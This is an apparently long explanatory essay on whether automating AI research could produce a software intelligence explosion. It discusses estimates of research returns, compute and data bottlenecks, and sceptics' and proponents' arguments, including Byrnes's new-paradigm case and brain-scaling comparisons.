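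Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points on 92 pairs. Even the best model's 60% is therefore less than two standard deviations above chance, and the newer models' lower scores don't show that judgement has got worse. But those scores also give no sign that judgement is improving as quickly as coding has. All the proposals are about safety, where experts themselves often disagree.

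Anthropic, by contrast, claims that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, and that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm changes, according to The Decoder. But that percentage is a poor measure of how much people's decisions matter, because a project may involve hundreds of small choices about what to run next and only one about which question to study.

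Poor judgement matters most when tests are slow or hard to interpret. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could test a mediocre idea, get a score in half an hour and move on. But when methods show their value only in large training runs, somebody has to choose the few that get the compute. Some research has no reliable score at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on such problems could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

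### How quickly these results date

The speedrun includes successive models from the same companies, which gives some idea of how fast models are improving. Prime Intellect let promising runs continue past 24 hours, so the table compares each model's best run at the 24-hour mark.

| Developer | Older model | Gap to the human record closed | Newer model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 16% | Opus 5 | 36% |
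| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 | 7% | Kimi K3 | 22% |

The newer model closed more than twice as much of the gap in each case. Results vary a lot between runs, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, a failure by one generation of models is weak evidence about the next, and the models Epoch AI tested had successors before the write-up was finished. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

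High scores are limited evidence of research ability. METR pointed out in July 2026 that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or have one based on only 8 or 40 hours of work. Agents may also solve many textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. That would be a more realistic demonstration, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the company's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention the post-training run.

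Agents can speed up research without doing all of it. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training script run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This task, too, had an easily measured score, and METR counted hours of human work, so the figure doesn't show how much the newer model would speed up a project that spends most of its time waiting for chips.

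## Models of automated AI research when computing power is fixed

Suppose that agents eventually do all the work of today's AI researchers, while the stock of chips stays the same. Progress would probably speed up at first, because the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives a company more or better AI researchers, who can improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress keeps accelerating if the first effect is stronger, which is called a software intelligence explosion, and slows down, or "fizzles", if the second is stronger.

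### The returns parameter

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation for the growth of knowledge, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If AI does all the research, effort is the fixed stock of compute, c, multiplied by efficiency, so E = cA. Substituting this gives a growth rate of

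θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. The returns parameter r is λ/β, so the threshold for an explosion is r = 1.

In practical terms, doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example that starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month:

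| | Fizzle (r = 0.63) | Explosion (r = 1.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers available | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months taken | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the second case, the times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually stop real progress, but they could be far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation.

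Progress could also be fast while it is slowing down. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in 300 days.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which makes r about 1.07. It also collects earlier estimates, including two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

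| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Epoch AI trusts the chess estimate most, because the developers of the chess program Stockfish record every test of a proposed change and how much strength the change adds. In other fields, researchers often have only an average rate of progress over several years and a rough count of the people involved. The chess estimate of r is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are about 0.3, so software research has unusually high returns even if its r is slightly below 1.

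Eth and Davidson arrived at a higher range for r, from 1 to 4. They reasoned that better post-training and running models faster multiply the gains from better training, and that measures of efficiency don't capture new capabilities. They judged, without measuring, that each of these could as much as double r.

The simplest model also assumes that AI can already do every research task. Tadepalli drops this assumption and finds that an explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI must keep taking over tasks that only people can do, or those tasks will delay the rest. It must also need less and less computing power to run, or a fixed stock of chips will run too few AI researchers for the growing number of tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns parameter, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

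Tadepalli estimates the first parameter from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, while the efficiency parameter is 1.07, as shown in the table. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both parameters exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Because the ranges for the inputs are partly a matter of choice, this share is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. The share of draws that led to an explosion was 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

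Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. The main dispute about these models is whether a lack of compute for experiments would stop an explosion.

### How well can AI researchers replace chips?

More researchers could partly make up for a shortage of compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing the most promising ones and finding bugs before a run starts. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other.

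A common formula with equal weights for compute K and research labour L is

output = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity

Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, so output is 1, and then labour rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

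| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

The r needed for an explosion also depends on the elasticity, and Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Above an elasticity of 1, an r above 1 is enough. At an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight and labour a third, so r would have to exceed about 3. Below an elasticity of 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Even a fixed team of people would then make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

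### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If compute can easily replace people, companies should use much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is the percentage increase in compute per employee that accompanies a 1% increase in wages relative to the price of compute. They estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 yearly observations.

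In a second version of the model, the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This lowered the estimated elasticity to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

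The two versions disagree because the price of compute fell while the price of the largest experiments rose. For example, if the price of an arithmetic operation halves while the largest training runs grow fourfold, an experiment at the largest scale costs twice as much. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout the period. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that they were using it in place of people. If experiments were getting more expensive relative to wages, it suggests that the companies had to keep buying them because people could not replace them.

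The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's research spending, for 2024, and assumed from it that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the data cannot show whether companies ran fewer of them as they became more expensive. The ratio may also be wrong, since Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The first result is also fragile, because calculating compute prices differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

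Whitfill adds that the elasticity may fall over time. Progress could then accelerate for a while but slow once researchers have used up the easy ways to save compute.

### The case that compute will bind, and the replies

Researchers at Epoch AI argue that limited compute would stop a software intelligence explosion early. In a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research is similar, even unlimited AI labour would speed up progress only five- or sixfold, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. They also note that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms.

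In his Forethought reply, Davidson doubts that manufacturing is a good guide. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies typically varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, which AI researchers might do in days.

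Davidson also argues that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can respond that the important experiments are those near the size of the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't let the same chips run more of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good answer only if research produced that progress. If much of it came from using a few old methods in ever larger training runs, it could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments slowed research.

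Eth and Davidson argue that small experiments might replace many large ones, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out whether a new one will still help in a large model, and many methods that looked good in small tests have failed in larger ones.

They consider training time a smaller obstacle. If each new generation takes months to train, progress cannot double every few days. But a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. As long as each run is shorter than the last, training time delays an explosion but doesn't prevent it. However, less of each gain then goes into making the AI researchers better.

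Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. One reason is that researchers may have kept making easy discoveries because growing compute let them be the first to try ideas at each new scale.

The two sides' forecasts are closer than one would expect from their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of a similar gain.

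### Ho's two corrections

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho makes two corrections to the usual estimates of r. The first raises r by assuming that efficiency grows faster. Many estimates assume threefold growth a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. Ho expects this change to raise r several-fold, but the formula gives a smaller increase because r depends on the logarithm of yearly growth. With Tadepalli's figure for research effort, r roughly doubles, from 1.28 with threefold growth to 2.68 with tenfold growth.

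The second correction lowers r. Because some methods save more compute in larger training runs, part of the measured progress would stop if compute were fixed. The question is how much would remain:

| Yearly efficiency growth | r if all progress continues | r if half continues | Share that must continue for r to stay above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.64 | 78% |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 1.34 | 37% |

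The retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a much smaller share. The scale-invariant improvements they measured came to only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, which Tadepalli converts to a growth rate of 0.09 a year. Dividing this by the growth rate of research effort gives an r of about 0.1. This is too low for software as a whole, because the experiments left out post-training and most improvements in data, but it shows how much r depends on how much progress would continue without larger training runs.

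The appendix to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T)·T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until T grows.

Ho thinks that enough good methods for a fixed amount of compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. The historical record cannot show which explanation is right, because compute has kept growing. Given both corrections, Ho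 now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether today's AI systems, which do only part of the research, improve their successors enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from better algorithms.

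They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the Rosetta Stone work. They set the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, so each extra point on the index must add about 1/6.5, or 15%, to research effort.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the effect of each point to be growing.

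This conclusion also depends on the rate of software progress. With Ho's figure of tenfold growth, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a true fourfold gain would be enough. But people's work is only one input to research, so making people four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

### Would data run out?

AI progress has also relied on more and better data, much of it written by people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this reliance would slow an explosion but not stop it. A shortage of text matters least, because better methods need less data to reach the same capability and researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

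Improving data quality is harder. Today's methods, such as filtering web pages and paying experts to demonstrate their work, draw on skills that people already have. Once AI is better than the best people, it has to create better examples itself, for instance by spending much longer on each problem.

New methods create another difficulty, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A method that AI invents would have no such literature. Automated researchers could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but do worse than them on methods invented by AI, until the automated researchers wrote enough training material or learned to need less of it.

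Forethought argues that these data problems slow every stage by roughly the same proportion. If successive doublings would have taken 16, 12 and 9 days, they might take 24, 18 and 13.5 instead, so progress would be slower but would still accelerate. The paper considers it unlikely that data problems would make the explosion take more than twice as long, but thinks they could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

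The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If better data become harder to create at every stage, r falls, and progress may stop accelerating. Past estimates of r may also be too high because they include gains from human data, and those gains cannot continue. Forethought accepts this reasoning for training compute. If progress were half as fast without larger training runs, it concedes, r would halve, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". The same reasoning should apply to data. If r is 1.28, losing a third of the gains without replacing them would lower it to 0.85.

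Some of those gains look temporary. Cunningham and colleagues say that filtering pretraining text was apparently a one-time boost, though they think AI could help produce more data for post-training. Forethought replies that data in many areas are already close to the best human level, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small. Reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human examples in some tasks where a program can check the answer, but how AI would produce them for choosing research questions is less clear.

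## Why the same evidence is used to argue for and against rapid self-improvement

People have drawn opposite forecasts from the retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader took them as evidence that better software alone would have fairly modest effects until companies greatly increased compute. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, took the same results as mild support for a sudden take-off after some future change in how AI works. They agree about past progress but disagree about whether future progress has to resemble it.

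### The sceptics' inference, step by step

Written out in full, the sceptics' argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Past gains in capability came mostly from more compute, more and better data, and engineering.
2. Researchers found the new algorithms that did help by costly trial and error, without special insight into intelligence.
3. Future gains will have to come the same way.
4. Automated researchers add labour, but chips, electricity and new data grow only as fast as people can build and collect them.
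5. Therefore automated researchers will speed up progress as earlier tools did, without causing an explosion.

The first two premises describe history, and the evidence for them is mixed. The fourth is nearly true by definition if the stock of chips is fixed. The argument depends mainly on the third, because it is the only premise that connects the history to a forecast.

Suppose that each year compute grows fourfold and better methods triple efficiency. Compute then accounts for 56% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If automated researchers made methods improve ten times as fast, efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold (3^10) in a year, and compute's share would fall to 11%. The 56% figure could not have predicted this change, because it measures how much compute contributed at past levels of research effort, and the forecast depends on what far more effort would achieve.

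The words "the same way" are also ambiguous. If they mean trial and error, the premise hardly helps the sceptics, because AI agents are good at running many tests that each need little compute. Their argument works only if finding new methods, or benefiting from them, takes more and more compute.

### Why future gains might need more compute

The sceptics' best argument is that people have already tried searching for better designs instead of relying on scale. Before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers were looking for changes in architecture. Thousands of able people have continued the search since then, and only a few of their ideas made a large difference. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues show staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year. If that many people found so little while their supply of chips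 was growing, more researchers with no extra chips should add even less.

Extra copies of an AI researcher may be especially unhelpful for finding new ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that agents can divide up tuning and scaling experiments but not insight, because each thought depends on the one before. On this view, a thousand agents would not reach a new idea a thousand times sooner than one.

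The physical inputs have limits too. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, much faster than the economy, which is possible only while AI is a small part of it. If spending on AI were 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 81% after four years, so growth would have to slow well before then. Politics could slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

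This is a serious case, but the need for serial insight limits the value of more copies of an AI system, not of faster ones. *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes that a system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of serial thought in a few days. The limit on progress would then have to come from experiments. The past search is also an imperfect test because chips were becoming more plentiful while it took place.

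Even if the sceptical arguments are right, they would not limit what AI could achieve through bounded self-improvement under human direction, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). The survey sums up the sceptical literature in three claims: models that train on their own output without any outside signal get worse, physical limits may prevent explosive growth even with such a signal, and current systems lack the judgement to choose good research problems.

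### A new paradigm might start from a different place

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about machine learning. According to one, people working on a problem soon get close to the best efficiency their hardware and data allow. According to the other, many improvements remain, worth orders of magnitude in total, and finding them takes thousands of person-years. Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits the first view better, since he credits changes to the core learning algorithm after the Transformer with perhaps a factor of ten.

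A sceptic would conclude that automated researchers have little left to find. Byrnes concludes that if researchers exhaust one paradigm's possibilities quickly, they would do the same with a new paradigm, whose abilities could then rise very suddenly.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes a paradigm based on a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. People can found companies and invent sciences that evolution never prepared them for, so such an algorithm exists, although nobody knows how it works. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level version from scratch would take about one consumer graphics card, and that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. He says that the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes continued progress with language models, has millions of person-years over the same range. The whole change would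 take at most about two years, even if AI did none of the research.

Someone who makes this argument can accept the first two premises for language models and still reject the third. Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids, like the programming library PyTorch. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert likewise doubts that agents will supply the paradigm shifts that new kinds of AI need. Lambert infers that there will be no fast take-off, while Byrnes infers that one will start with something other than language models.

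The sceptics have a good answer about speed. The core of a language model is simple enough to explain in a short guide, yet making it work well took years. The first versions of a new paradigm would probably be inefficient, so developers would run them on the largest clusters and combine them with language models, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes replies that gradual change requires an obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he cannot see what it would be. But people often fail to foresee obstacles in technology that nobody has built.

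A new paradigm might also keep most of the old one. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks on the way to current models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. It then discusses how far back the next paradigm would have to branch off. One that branched off after the Transformer might arrive soon but would still need large amounts of compute, while the sudden take-off that Byrnes expects requires an earlier branch.

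Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis as a comparison to explain why nobody has found the brain's algorithm yet. Mathematicians still hadn't proved the hypothesis when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that an answer can be hard to find without being complicated, since many proofs that took a lot of work to discover look elegant in hindsight.

Byrnes's figures for compute and effort rest largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. If he is right, they describe what such a paradigm could do, but they are little evidence that one is close. In 2025 he estimated that human-level AI of this kind was 5 to 25 years away. His argument therefore weakens the sceptics' conclusion much more as a general rule about AI than as a forecast for language models over the next few years.

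### If new methods appear only at new scales

In August 2026, Forethought considered what follows if most valuable methods depend on scale. It cited a projection by Gundlach and colleagues that, with compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months.

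Even the slower rate is misleading, because it comes mostly from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. The fitted curves imply that this switch gave a roughly 50-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. All other changes together gave about a threefold gain, or a doubling every five years. If future progress at fixed compute continues at only that pace, automated researchers would have to work many times faster than people to match the earlier overall pace.

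But Forethought points out that the same finding can raise the estimate. It describes the possible improvements as a series of pools, each of which opens when training runs reach a certain size. Past progress then shows how much researchers found in the pools that were open to them, but gives little indication of how much the next one holds. If an intelligence explosion began after training runs had grown from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods to find that do not work at all today.

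Larger runs would also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers could notice the gain without careful tuning or much judgement. More compute can therefore substitute for some of the research taste that AI agents lack.

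A sceptic can answer that somebody has to build larger machines before researchers can find the methods that need them. That is a good answer for an explosion on today's hardware, but a weaker one for an explosion that starts later, because the new chips would already exist when AI took over the research. If methods depend heavily on scale, sceptics also can't rely on the slow progress at 10^18 FLOP, since it is a poor guide to what researchers would find with a fixed stock of much larger machines.

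### Trial and error is work that AI can do

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that better data drove much of the progress in pretraining, but argues that automated researchers might speed up progress for this very reason. Many of the improvements came from training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. This took little insight, so automated researchers could do it themselves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it plausible that AI already helps create or select training data for its successors, through the outputs of reasoning models.

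On Greenblatt's argument, the second premise counts against the sceptics' conclusion, because a long series of measurable trials is much easier to automate than a method that depends on rare insight. The premise supports the sceptics only where each trial takes a lot of compute, and most of the tests used to choose training text were small.

The sceptics can reply that a faster search runs out sooner. Selecting pages from the same archive can bring only limited gains, and better-than-human data are harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple formula for how progress of this kind stalls. Suppose that training depends on two processes whose compute costs add up, and that AI can improve only the second:

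1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, AI that improves only the second process can at most double A. Progress would then stop unless AI learned to improve the first process too. This is Amdahl's law applied to training compute instead of research time. Some processes also have their own ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

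The result could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends when AI has improved the parts it can test. It might also be narrow, with AI becoming much better at mathematics, algorithm optimization and other work that a computer can check, but improving slowly at tasks with no clear score. A spurt would still be faster than any progress earlier tools produced, so it fits neither the sceptics' conclusion nor the prediction of a lasting explosion.

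### What more of the same did for brains

On one reading, human evolution shows that gains without redesign can be large, although the sceptics' argument can suggest they must be modest. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, people have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain in terms of neuron count, and says that our superior cognition might simply reflect the larger number. If so, having roughly three times as many neurons, without a redesign, helped produce a species that can do science.

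However, neurons need energy, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors could grow more of them because they overcame a limit on their energy supply. This is close to the sceptics' argument about AI, since the gain could not happen until more of a scarce input was available. An AI company with a fixed stock of chips faces a similar limit.

Size alone is not enough either. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, and humans have about three times as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as the elephant did. The human brain also developed differently from those of other primates in several ways. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* attributes its growth to many cycles that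 reinforced one another, some of them across generations. The comparison shows that scaling a good design can have large effects, but not that scale caused the whole difference or that the next threefold increase would have as large an effect.

A neural network, like a brain and unlike an ordinary tool, contains the procedures it uses to reason. These are stored in its weights, so training a larger network on more data produces a different reasoner, even if the training method stays the same. If that network then does AI research, scaling has improved the researcher as well as the equipment. So even if the first premise is entirely true, it doesn't follow that AI is an ordinary tool.

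A sceptic can accept this and still point out that each larger network needs more chips, but AI revenue can help pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which more capable systems earn more money, which buys the chips and data to build still more capable systems. AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, although investors still provide much of what the companies spend. This loop could accelerate progress even if every future gain came from scaled inputs. It would be slower than a software explosion, because each round requires building factories and power stations and finding customers.
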